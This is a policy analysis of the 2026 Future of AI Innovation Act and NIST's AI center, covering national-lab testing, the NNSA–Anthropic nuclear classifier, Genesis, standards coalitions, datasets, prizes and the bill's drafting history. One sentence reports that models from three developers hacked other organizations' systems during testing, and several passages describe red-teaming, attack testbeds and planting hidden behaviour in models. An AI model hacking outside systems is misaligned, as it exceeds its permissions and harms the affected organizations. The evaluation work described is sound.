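Some limit on access is reasonable. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how partnerships between AI companies and the laboratories make intellectual property theft more damaging. Sensitive data also moves among more organizations, some with weaker security than others. The simplest solution would be to add the Department of Energy and the laboratory contractors working on a test to the list of those with access, and hold them to the same secrecy rules.

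### What the laboratories already do

The laboratories have tested AI models for years without this bill. The Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear arsenal, leads the government's testing of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to *AI*, the department's overview of its national security work. The department also coordinates work across the government to assess chemical, biological and other threats.

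The best-documented example is NNSA's work with the developer Anthropic, which Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) brought to public attention. By Anthropic's account, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming its Claude models in a secure environment. The company does not give the results in that account, but it says it then worked with NNSA and the laboratories to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones.

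NNSA could not give Anthropic classified information, so it wrote a list of warning signs that it could lawfully share, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so it then generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some harmful and some innocent, based on examples from NNSA. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled these prompts correctly, and Anthropic used NNSA's comments to refine the classifier over several rounds.

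In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the test prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). By contrast, nearly all of the questions that real users ask about nuclear subjects are innocent.

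The absence of false alarms is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. If there were 400 prompts, only about 108 were innocent, and a classifier that wrongly flags almost 3% of innocent conversations would have roughly a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on them. After Anthropic began using the classifier on some of its real traffic, the classifier flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system that reviewed flagged conversations in groups recognized them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rates for live use.

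The center works with the laboratories through the TRAINS Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists ten national laboratories among the first members in November 2024, along with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The members contribute experts and equipment, develop new evaluations and carry out joint red-teaming. This work is already quite close to what Section 102 describes, but NIST's announcement includes no test results for judging the taskforce's work.

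National laboratories also test AI that runs important equipment. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California helped launch the Mjölnir AI Testbed in April 2026 for models used in the energy sector, such as those that help manage the power grid. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), a utility or its supplier uploads a model and chooses from a set of attacks. The platform measures how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how well it performs when something fails. Because each model can face the same attacks, a utility can compare two products before choosing one. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee use a tool called Lantern to evaluate attacks of this kind.

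### The Genesis Mission

The laboratories' largest AI effort is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). The mission mainly uses AI for science, though some of its work concerns the security of AI tools. The Department of Energy leads it, and more than a dozen federal agencies now take part.

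The Department of Energy offered $293 million for research teams in 2026 and had a first-year total of 297 projects by October, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That month, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and in credits that can pay for computing but not salaries. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026).

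Genesis makes the bill's materials testbed look largely redundant. About two weeks before the senators introduced the bill, the Department of Energy published 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) lists AI-driven autonomous laboratories and advanced manufacturing among them. In October the White House also announced a joint investment by the department and NSF in autonomous laboratories. Section 103 would add NIST's measurement expertise, which is useful for checking an AI system's output about a new material. But NIST could contribute this to Genesis without a new program.

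The mission also competes for resources. Zhang wrote that Darío Gil, the Department of Energy official who leads it, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Even if he is right, a laboratory director with hundreds of Genesis projects to support may have little capacity left for NIST's tests, particularly if no one pays for them.

### Would the program add anything?

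The case that Section 102 would duplicate existing work has become stronger since February. In June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order overlaps heavily with the first priority in Section 102. It gives NIST a consulting role and does not name the Department of Energy.

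NIST is also adding to its own tests. In July it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on data their developers have not seen (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). DualChem, the chemistry benchmark Scale AI made with the center, covers part of the chemical threat.

Section 102 requires officials to use "existing solutions to the maximum extent practicable" and lets them use a program that was running before enactment, so they could build on TRAINS. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, said in the Senate Commerce Committee release that the testbeds would align the center's work with the Genesis Mission.

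Section 104 goes further and requires the secretary of commerce to ensure "no duplication" with the Department of Energy's research or with "relevant industries". This is too strict. Developers already test their own models, and a government evaluator often needs to repeat those tests to check that the developer got them right. The rule would also apply to the center, so a secretary who disliked the center's work could cite the rule as a reason to cut back evaluations. Yet the rule does not mention NSA, where the overlap on hacking is now greatest.

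Some duplication would be useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the June order because NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers with secure facilities act as independent assessors. The centers it names work with the Defense Department, but the national laboratories could do the same kind of work.

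More programs would also mean more requests to the same few developers, who could refuse any of them under this bill. A House proposal, the ATOMIC Act, would create another program at the laboratories, for nuclear risks alone. It would require developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years to give that program access, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). If Congress passed both bills, it would need to decide which program would test models for nuclear risks, or developers might have to prepare the same model twice.

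Section 102 would probably add little to nuclear testing, because NNSA has the expertise and already works directly with developers. It could add more for companies without such a relationship, especially small ones that sell agents or robots. The cheaper tests may be the most valuable part, because universities and independent evaluators could use them without a laboratory or a security clearance. Officials could name TRAINS as the required program and change little in its daily work, but they would then have to give Congress an evaluation of it and offer testing to any company that sells a foundation model.

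## What else would the bill set up?

Four other parts of the bill cover international coalitions on AI standards, public datasets, prize competitions and a report on rules that slow AI down. The bill provides no money for any of them, and the duties it would create vary a good deal in strength:

| Section | Who would act | Task | Deadline | Binding or optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Head of NIST, with other officials | Form coalitions with like-minded governments | None | Binding, but only to try |
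| 201 | Director of the White House science office | List priority datasets and report to Congress | None for the list, one year for the report | Binding, but creating the datasets is optional |
| 202 | The same director and several agencies | Choose challenges and hold prize competitions | One year to start the program, which ends after five | Choosing is binding, holding competitions is optional |
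| 121 | Head of the Government Accountability Office | Report on rules that impede AI innovation | One year | Binding |

### Coalitions on standards

Section 111 would have the head of NIST "seek to form alliances or coalitions with like-minded governments" so that more of the testing methods that international bodies adopt come from the United States. If an adopted method suits one country's products, companies elsewhere may have to redesign theirs to sell abroad. The partners would also share research data and expertise, work out how to protect AI models from hackers, and try to stop adversaries from exploiting joint research. The Senate Commerce Committee release says the bill "forms a coalition with U.S. allies", but the bill's wording would only require the head of NIST to try to form one.

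The secretaries of commerce, energy and state would help set "technology trust criteria" for partners. The criteria would have to support the World Trade Organization's principles for standards work, such as openness and decisions by consensus. Every partner would need a high level of scientific and technological advancement, export controls, research security measures, safety standards and what the officials consider "sufficient" protection of intellectual property.

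China is the only country that Section 111 excludes by name. It could not join until the US Trade Representative found, in a yearly report to Congress, that China had kept the promises it made when it entered the World Trade Organization in 2001. Even then, the officials in charge would have to send Congress a second report that justified exchanging information with China, assessed the risk of losing technology to it and explained how they would handle human rights concerns.

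Such a finding is a long way off. USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China’s WTO Compliance* (2026) devotes nearly 50 pages to specific trade concerns, including industrial subsidies, technology transfer, poultry and films. USTR's *Request for Comments and Notice of Public Hearing Concerning China’s Compliance* (2026) scheduled a hearing on the next edition for 30 September.

Trade compliance is a poor measure of whether to share AI research with China, and in practice the condition amounts to an indefinite ban. Some of China's trade promises bear on AI because they cover technical standards and intellectual property, but China could settle every dispute about poultry and films and still be a security risk.

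The ban is fairly narrow, though. American companies could still work alongside Chinese ones in ISO and similar bodies. The ban also doesn't clearly cover direct talks between the two governments, which *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a topic of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September.

China is also building its own group. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to create an intergovernmental AI body headquartered in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). A poorer country that isn't technologically advanced enough for the American group might find the Shanghai body easier to join. Section 111 allows "separate engagement with emerging economies" but doesn't require it.

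Section 301 deals with foreign influence on individual researchers. It would apply two existing sets of research security rules to everything done under the bill, without adding new ones. Broadly, these rules bar participants in certain foreign talent recruitment programs and make applicants for federal research money disclose their other funding.

### The network that already exists

The United States already belongs to a group that does part of this work. The center founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,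 Evaluation, and Science after meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The United Kingdom became coordinator at the same time, according to its government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The members mainly try to agree on how to test AI models. In February 2026 they published points of consensus and open questions on automated testing, and by July they had completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Two institutes can easily get different scores for the same model if one gives it more attempts or marks its answers more generously. The guidance therefore covers the settings for running a model and the criteria for scoring it, according to Britain's AI Security Institute in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It also covers elicitation,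 the work testers do to get a model's best performance. Without it, they may underestimate what the model can do.

The US already has considerable influence on this work. The guidance builds on a NIST document about benchmark testing, and NIST wrote that the early consensus reflected many of the center's efforts. One of the center's stated aims in the network is to "counter authoritarian influence", which is close to the language of Section 111. The members plan to look next at AI agents, where there are fewer agreed methods.

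A Section 111 coalition would have a broader role than the network. It would promote American standards in international bodies, pool research resources and coordinate ways to protect technology, none of which is the network's main work. But it might exclude some of the network's members. Kenya could have trouble meeting the test of technological advancement. The European Union might not qualify because the criteria are written for countries, and officials might not consider it like-minded because it regulates AI much more heavily than the Trump administration would like.

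Under Section 111, the head of NIST would have to use existing international agreements where practicable, so the network could serve as a starting point. But the section doesn't mention the network or require the United States to stay in it. The center's function G, which includes coordinating with "counterpart international institutions", would give American participation a firmer basis.

The administration has also found partners for scientific cooperation without the bill. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a declaration on using AI to speed up scientific discovery and widen researchers' access to computing. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that the White House science office led the effort. The declaration overlaps with the research part of Section 111, though endorsing a declaration is much easier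 than sharing data.

### Public datasets

Federal agencies hold large amounts of data that could help train AI systems, but much of it is badly labeled, inconsistent or hard to find. Section 201 would have the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy list priorities for creating or improving public datasets that are curated, meaning selected, cleaned and documented. The director would have to name 20 datasets from federally funded research, find a place to host the curated data, and take public comments before finishing the list.

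The list would favor data that private companies are unlikely to pay for, which is sensible because a company has little reason to fund a dataset that its competitors can use for free. A committee of federal agencies "may" then create or improve the datasets but does not have to, so the list might not lead to any new or better data. The Senate Commerce Committee release again goes further than the text by claiming that the bill directs science agencies to make curated datasets available.

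The Protein Data Bank is probably the best example of what public data can do for AI. Researchers started this archive of three-dimensional protein shapes in 1971 with seven structures, and US science agencies have long helped fund it. DeepMind used about 170,000 of its structures to train AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is roughly as good as laboratory methods. DeepMind has since released more than 200 million predicted structures. Repeating the laboratory work behind the training data would cost about $17 billion, at the commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, and no AI company would have spent that much on a speculative project.

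The Protein Data Bank is a single famous success, so it doesn't show how often such investments succeed. It also had advantages that most federal datasets lack. Scientific journals required researchers to deposit their structures in a standard format as a condition of publication, and the archive had almost 50 years to grow. The closest provision to that requirement in Section 201 is an instruction to consider requiring federally funded researchers to disclose nonproprietary, nonsensitive data that AI models use in their research. The director would report to Congress on lessons learned and ways to get researchers to share more, but wouldn't have to measure whether anyone used the datasets.

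Public data is less useful for Section 201's other purpose, testing models, because developers can train on it. Some of the evaluation data would have to stay private, as DualChem's questions do.

Agencies would have to follow existing privacy law, including the standards for the National Secure Data Service, a federal project for analyzing sensitive records without exposing them. They could still withhold information from a public dataset, and no one would have to disclose trade secrets. The director would also have to consider whether releasing a dataset could threaten national security. For example, it might be better not to release detailed measurements of dangerous viruses.

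The security limits are harder to reconcile with the section's purpose. Agencies could not share data with any country whose conduct the secretary of commerce found harmful to American national security or foreign policy, but anyone in such a country can download a file from an open website. The committee would have to put some of the data behind an identity check, or read "data sharing" as covering only direct arrangements between governments. The report to Congress would have to include advice on secure computing environments where approved users could work with restricted data. Such environments would be a reasonable solution for sensitive records, though the records would no longer be public in the ordinary sense.

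### Prize competitions

Agencies have had general authority to offer prizes since 2010, so Section 202 would mostly add a list of subjects and some extra rules. Unlike a grant, which pays researchers before anyone knows whether they will succeed, a prize pays only for a result. This lets an agency set a problem without guessing who can solve it, but it favors teams that can afford to lose.

The White House science director would have to draw up priorities, and officials including the heads of NIST and DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency) would have to choose challenges. The secretaries of commerce and transportation and the head of NSF "may" then hold prize competitions if Congress provides the money, but the section would not require them to.

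The U.S. Senate text suggests 14 priorities for the bill's prizes, ranging from detecting fentanyl at the border to designing ship engines and replacing outdated government software. Both the prizes and the list of priorities are optional. Several priorities concern safety. One is to better understand why advanced AI works, with interpretability (working out how a model's internal processes produce its answers), control, steerability and robustness against foreign adversaries as examples. The bill doesn't define "control", but alongside these terms it could well include keeping an AI system within its instructions. This is the bill's clearest reference to that problem, which is missing from the center's functions.

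Each challenge would need a precise problem, a target and a way to verify success. Verification is easy enough for fentanyl detection, because organizers can hide known samples in vehicles and count how many each system finds. Interpretability has no comparable set of known answers. Organizers could train a hidden behavior into a model and reward the team that discovers it, but a method that finds planted behavior might miss behavior that arises by accident.

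DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws, shows what a well-defined prize can achieve. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the organizers planted 63 flaws across 54 million lines of code for the final. The seven teams' systems together found 54 of them (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), compared with 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers hadn't planted. The teams spent about $152 per task on average, and all seven agreed to release their systems for anyone to use.

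The $152 excludes the prizes and the cost of developing the systems. DARPA (2024) planned to award $29.5 million in total, nearly three times the center's annual budget. The underlying language models also improved a great deal between the two rounds, so the higher scores weren't due to the contest alone.

Results outside the contest were good but uneven. DARPA offered another $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reported. DARPA paid $10,000 per flaw, or $830,000 in total. The teams had to adapt their systems, which they had built to find planted flaws and report them to a scoring program. Companies that run critical infrastructure were slow to adopt the technology. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them.

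Under Section 202, prizewinners would have to be American companies, citizens or permanent residents, and all the research would have to take place in the United States. The team that won DARPA's contest included experts from Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, and these rules might have kept some of them out. Barring such partners fits poorly with Section 111, which aims to increase research cooperation with friendly countries.

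The bill would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, study federal prizes as a whole, which no one can judge from one contest. GAO would ask whether the winning technology would have appeared without a prize, and whether a grant would have worked as well. These are the right questions, but the report would be due about 18 months after enactment, by which time agencies may have designed their first competitions. A second GAO study would cover the bill's own prizes, but that report would be due before any were likely to exist. The whole section of the bill would expire after five years, which leaves time for perhaps two contests as long as DARPA's.

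### A report on rules that impede AI

Section 121 would give GAO a year to report on "regulatory impediments to innovation" in AI. The report would have to include examples of federal laws and regulations that affect AI companies, and of energy and infrastructure rules that "unduly burden" AI systems. GAO would also assess how well federal agencies use AI, for instance to fight fraud. Because GAO works for Congress, this work would depend less on White House support than the bill's other duties would.

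The section's heading mentions "risks and obstacles", but the required contents are nearly all about obstacles. GAO would recommend ways to "increase the rate of innovation", but would not have to examine what a rule protects people from or where a new rule might be needed. A rule that delays a data center may also protect a town's water supply, and Congress would need both facts to decide whether to keep the rule.

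GAO would also have to account for the effect of voluntary standards that the government helped write, which could include the center's own guidance. The examples the bill requires are all federal, even though much of the industry's complaint is about state laws. Section 121 would not repeal or suspend any of the rules GAO identifies.

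## What happened to the 2024 bill, and what changed in the new one?

Most of the provisions described so far date from 2024. The four sponsors of S. 3952 introduced its predecessor, S. 4178, on 18 April of that year, when Democrats controlled the Senate and Cantwell chaired the Commerce Committee. The bill had nine sponsors by the end of the year, according to the official text, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). It never reached a floor vote, even though one sponsor was Chuck Schumer, who as majority leader had more say than anyone over which bills did.

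### The committee vote

The committee pulled the bill from a meeting in May 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), and took it up again on 31 July. In the week of the vote, more than 45 companies, universities and other organizations sent a letter asking Congress to authorize the AI Safety Institute, as the center was then called (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) organized the letter with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Amazon signed it. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill itself that week, according to Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances*.

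The main opponent was Ted Cruz of Texas, then the committee's senior Republican, who had filed dozens of amendments. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) describes one that would have replaced the whole bill, imposed a 10-year moratorium on the AI regulations in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and required Congress to approve all major AI rules from the Commerce Department. The committee did not adopt the amendment.

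At least one of Cruz's other amendments passed, MeriTalk reported. It would have given the president seven days to forbid federal agencies to promote any of 13 listed ideas. Nine concern race and sex, such as the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist, and four concern AI directly. Agencies could no longer have encouraged developers to prevent "disparate impacts", meaning worse results for one group even if unintended, or to check for them before releasing a product. For example, NIST could not have advised a company to check whether its hiring software rejected more women than men. Critics saw the amendment as an attempt to undo protections in Biden's order, according to IT Brew (2024).

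The committee then approved S. 4178 by voice vote, in which senators call out "aye" or "no" and no one records the names. The vote doesn't show how many senators agreed with Cruz. On the same day, the committee approved another AI bill, the CREATE AI Act, by a recorded vote of 19 to 7. Cruz did not speak for all Republicans. The office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, put her name first in the headline announcing the result, *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024).

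### Cruz's case against the bill

Cruz's main argument was about regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules that should restrain them. In his opening statement, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he argued that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their own products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the new bureaucracy. He said this protects large companies from competition and drives innovation to China.

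He also called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical" and said the committee was following Europe, where, in his view, officials manage the industry too closely. He wanted Congress to pass only narrow laws against specific harms, such as his own bill on fake explicit images of real people. He disliked the institute's connection to Biden's order and said the institute was "run by White House political officials and members of big tech". As evidence of NIST's leanings, he cited its guidance on generative AI, which listed misinformation, environmental damage and social bias among the risks.

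The sponsors replied that the work was voluntary and already under way. Cantwell said the bill followed recommendations from the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that she and Young had created through an earlier bill. Young said voluntary standards would leave room for innovation while accounting for risks. The July letter came closest to answering the charge of capture, with the claim that a statute would ensure that "companies of all sizes" kept a voice in developing standards (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2024).

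The comparison with Europe was weak, because S. 4178, like its successor, would have given NIST no new enforcement power. The worry about capture was more reasonable, because large developers supported the bill and nothing in it limited how many consortium seats they could hold. But voluntary guidance burdens small companies only if customers or later laws require them to follow it. In that case, a statute that let the institute favor large companies' test methods could have done some harm.

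Cruz's claim that the dangers were theoretical has held up less well. He was talking about catastrophes such as human extinction, which have not happened. But by the summer of 2026, models from three developers had hacked other organizations' systems during testing. A testing office might have helped find this kind of behavior earlier.

### How the bill failed

In an October 2024 letter, ITI and ARI (2024) asked the leaders of both chambers to authorize the institute before that Congress ended. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that the House Science Committee had already approved its own version, H.R. 9497. With little time left, the realistic plan was to attach the text to the annual defense bill. Axios reported that a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, objected, and the text was not included.

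The election had also made delay more attractive to opponents. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and in November Trump won the presidency and Republicans won the Senate. A senator who disliked the institute could now wait a few weeks instead of having to defeat the bill.

The Senate passed the defense bill on 18 December. On the same day, more than four months after the committee's vote, Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the full Senate. That is the last entry in the timeline in The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Cruz now chairs the committee that has to consider the new bill.

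Cantwell filed no written report with the bill. Committees normally use such reports to explain what each clause is for, and agencies and judges often consult them when the wording is unclear. A report might have settled, for example, whether "deidentified" information can include a model's name.

The cost estimate was nearly as thin. The Congressional Budget Office's *Legislation Ordered Reported by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2024) gives the bill a single line in a table. The entry shows no effect on revenue or on direct spending, which needs no yearly appropriation, and lists the spending that Congress would have to appropriate as "Not estimated". That spending would have covered the institute and the testbeds, so senators had no official estimate of what either would cost.

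### Three versions of the text

There are three versions to compare. At its July 2024 meeting, the Senate Commerce Committee replaced the April text with a substitute by Cantwell and Young, according to its *Executive Session* (2024). The 2026 bill builds on that substitute.

| | April 2024 | July 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation |
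| Mission | Help develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI, help agencies use AI, promote standards and innovation | Help develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Same as July 2024 |
| Functions | 20 | 7 | 17 |
| Mentions of safety | In the name and the functions | In the name only | In neither |
| AI Action Plan of July 2025 | Not yet written | Not yet written | One reference, on datasets |
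| Money | No amount, but the institute could accept gifts | No amount for the institute, up to $1.25 million a year for a foundation to support NIST | No amount |
| Staff | A director with power to hire, and a rise from 15 to 30 in NIST's quota of specially appointed technical experts | The same rise in the quota, but no director | Same as July 2024 |

The 2024 bill dropped safety from the institute's functions in July, when a Democrat still chaired the committee and Biden was president. The April version directed the institute to develop practices for the "safe development" of AI. The July version changed this to "reliable and secure development", and the 2026 bill has only "secure". The 2026 name change was therefore the last step in a process that began before the Trump administration took office.

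The July rewrite also removed most of the institute's direct testing duties. Under the April text, the institute would have had to "perform regular benchmarking and capability evaluations", research how to measure the safety of models, and evaluate what might happen when someone retrains a foundation model for another purpose. It would also have developed ways for agencies to track incidents in which AI systems caused harm. The July text replaced these duties with vaguer ones, and the Future of Life Institute's complaint about verbs such as "supporting" applies to that version.

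The committee also added clauses, absent from the April version, that let a developer decide what was confidential. It removed a provision that would have allowed the program for testing foundation models to publish reports for a general audience. The sponsors presumably accepted the committee's changes to win over Republicans and developers, but the changes weakened the institute and the bill still didn't pass.

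### What the sponsors added and dropped in 2026

The sponsors kept all seven functions, with small changes, and added ten. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, says the new version reflects the center's "pro-innovation rebranding" and the priorities of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's main policy document on AI. The bill mentions the plan only once, as something for the White House science director to consider when choosing datasets.

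The plan influenced the bill much more than this one reference suggests. It recommended twice-yearly meetings on evaluating AI, resources for agencies that want to run their own evaluations, minimum quality standards for scientific data, and a hackathon, all of which are now in the bill. The plan spread its recommendations across many agencies, but the sponsors gave several of them to one small office, which probably explains why the center's functions are so mixed. Including them makes the bill easier for a Republican administration to support, but it also makes the center less focused.

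The new bill drops two parts of the 2024 bill. One would have created a Foundation for Standards and Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement), a nonprofit that could raise private money to support NIST. It could have paid for fellowships, research and better facilities, and NIST could have given it between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year. This might have helped an underfunded institute, but the donors could have included AI developers, which would be awkward when the institute tests their products. The foundation would have had to publish its donors' names every year and limit their control over how it used their gifts.

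The new bill also omits Cruz's list of 13 forbidden ideas. Republicans had less need for it by 2026, because the AI Action Plan had already called for NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risks. Democrats were unlikely to insist on keeping it.

A provision closer to Cruz's complaint about capture has survived. Fellows, contractors and others who work on AI for an agency under the bill without being federal employees would have to certify that they will not perform "inherently governmental functions", meaning work that only officials should do. Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, would report every year on who these people work for and who pays them. It is unclear whether Cruz proposed this provision, but the reports would give Congress a way to check his claim that AI companies place their people in government.

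### Traces of the old drafts

The current text is a star print, a corrected reprint that replaces a bill's first printing. It dates from March 2026 and does not mark what it corrected. Several mistakes remain, most of them from 2024:

- Agencies may share datasets with a research program "in accordance with Executive Order 14110". This is Biden's order, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.
- The prize competitions would be in a new section 5107 of an existing law, but GAO would have to study competitions under section 5108. The drafters presumably renumbered the section and missed these references.
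- One clause mentions the director of the center. The April 2024 version would have created that post, but the later ones do not.
- GAO would have to base its recommendations on AI rules on five items, the fifth of which is the recommendations themselves.

A judge would have little trouble with any of these. The outdated order is the most embarrassing because Republicans had campaigned on repealing it, but sharing the datasets is optional anyway.

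Two other drafting errors could matter more. One is in Section 111, which gives "the Director" a part in deciding which countries may join an American coalition on AI standards, without specifying which director. The April 2024 text defined the Director as the head of the White House science office. The July rewrite dropped that definition but kept the term, so a country that wanted to join, or an agency that wanted to keep it out, could not be sure who had to agree.

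The other apparent slip changes the rule on datasets. The 2024 bill required the White House science director to name 20 datasets that private companies were unlikely to pay for. In 2026 the sponsors inserted a new category, data from federally funded research, just before this one but did not update the cross-reference, so the requirement to name 20 datasets now applies to the new category. An agency's routine inspection records, which no company would pay to clean up, would no longer count toward the 20 because they don't come from research. The sponsors may have intended this, but it looks like a mistake.

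The Senate Commerce Committee's February 2026 release also uses the center's old name in a heading, "Authorizes the NIST AI Safety Institute to Develop AI Standards", although the next line uses the new name. Young's office corrected the heading in its own version.

A more misleading leftover in both releases is the promise of transparency documentation standards, which the bill doesn't mention. The April 2024 release, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Federal bill introduced* (2024), contains the same promise. It was accurate then because the April text included voluntary guidelines on documenting models and datasets. The committee deleted those guidelines that July, but the sponsors kept advertising them.

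The claim that the bill directs agencies to release curated datasets probably has a similar origin. The April 2024 text required agencies to fund or otherwise encourage the creation of such datasets, if Congress provided the money. The July text made this optional. The 2026 releases therefore partly describe a version of the bill that the committee rewrote more than two years ago.

### Who supports the new bill, and why

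The supporters quoted in February 2026 want different things from the center. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, wants the center to have more influence abroad and complains that the center's British counterpart has ten times the staff and funding. The bill would not address the funding gap. In a fuller statement in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, the association adds that the center's work would reduce national security risks and promote American AI in other countries.

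The Business Software Alliance expects government-led evaluations to build trust and so speed up the adoption of AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation also stresses adoption, and describes the center as a way to export American standards. He likes that the bill fits with the AI Action Plan. These groups value testing mainly because customers are more willing to buy a product that someone has checked.

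Groups that campaign for safeguards focus on the risks. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that American leadership means nothing if people can't trust the models. He praises the bill for writing federal testing into law and for excluding companies that foreign adversaries influence, and he asks Congress to follow it with a law on how AI affects workers and families. ARI's president, Brad Carson, makes a milder case, saying that cooperation between government, industry, universities and civil society would support research and keep the United States in the lead.

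The bill gives the center no enforcement power and requires almost nothing of anyone outside the government. The Congressional Budget Office found no mandates in the 2024 version, meaning it created no new legal duties for companies or for state and local governments. The 2026 additions are nearly all tasks for federal agencies. A trade group can therefore support the bill without burdening its members, and a safety group can support it as a first step while still demanding stricter laws.

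Still, industry support doesn't prove the center would be useless. Companies can benefit from common tests, as they do from common weights and measures. They also cannot check a model's answers against nuclear secrets on their own. A developer that takes safety seriously would presumably want a competent outside check, and might want its competitors to be checked too.

An amendment that went against some members' interests would be a better test of the coalition. If the committee required the center to publish its results for each model by name, the Alliance for Secure AI would have good reason to welcome the change, but the trade groups would have to ask whether their members would still volunteer their models. The sponsors might give in to such pressure, since they gave up public reports in the July 2024 rewrite.

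The 2024 bill drew opposition even though it demanded little. Cruz objected less to its requirements than to who would run the institute and what regulation might follow. The new name and the references to Trump's priorities partly answer that objection, because the White House officials in charge are now Republicans. Neither change addresses his concern about regulatory capture, and the support of so many technology companies could even strengthen it.

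## What has the center done without a statute?

The center kept working while the 2024 bill lapsed and its successor was still in committee. Its staff tested unreleased American models under agreements with the developers. They also published evaluations of Chinese models, which they could test without an agreement because the developers had already released them. NIST's documents cover this work fairly well but contain almost no results for the unreleased models.

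### Agreements with developers

The center announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and by then had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports.

NIST says the agreements cover tests before a model's release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. Later tests are useful because developers often change a model's safeguards or connect it to new tools after release. NIST also describes the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with rapid progress in AI. In its announcement, it does not mention a minimum period for testing or a duty to delay a release until the results are in.

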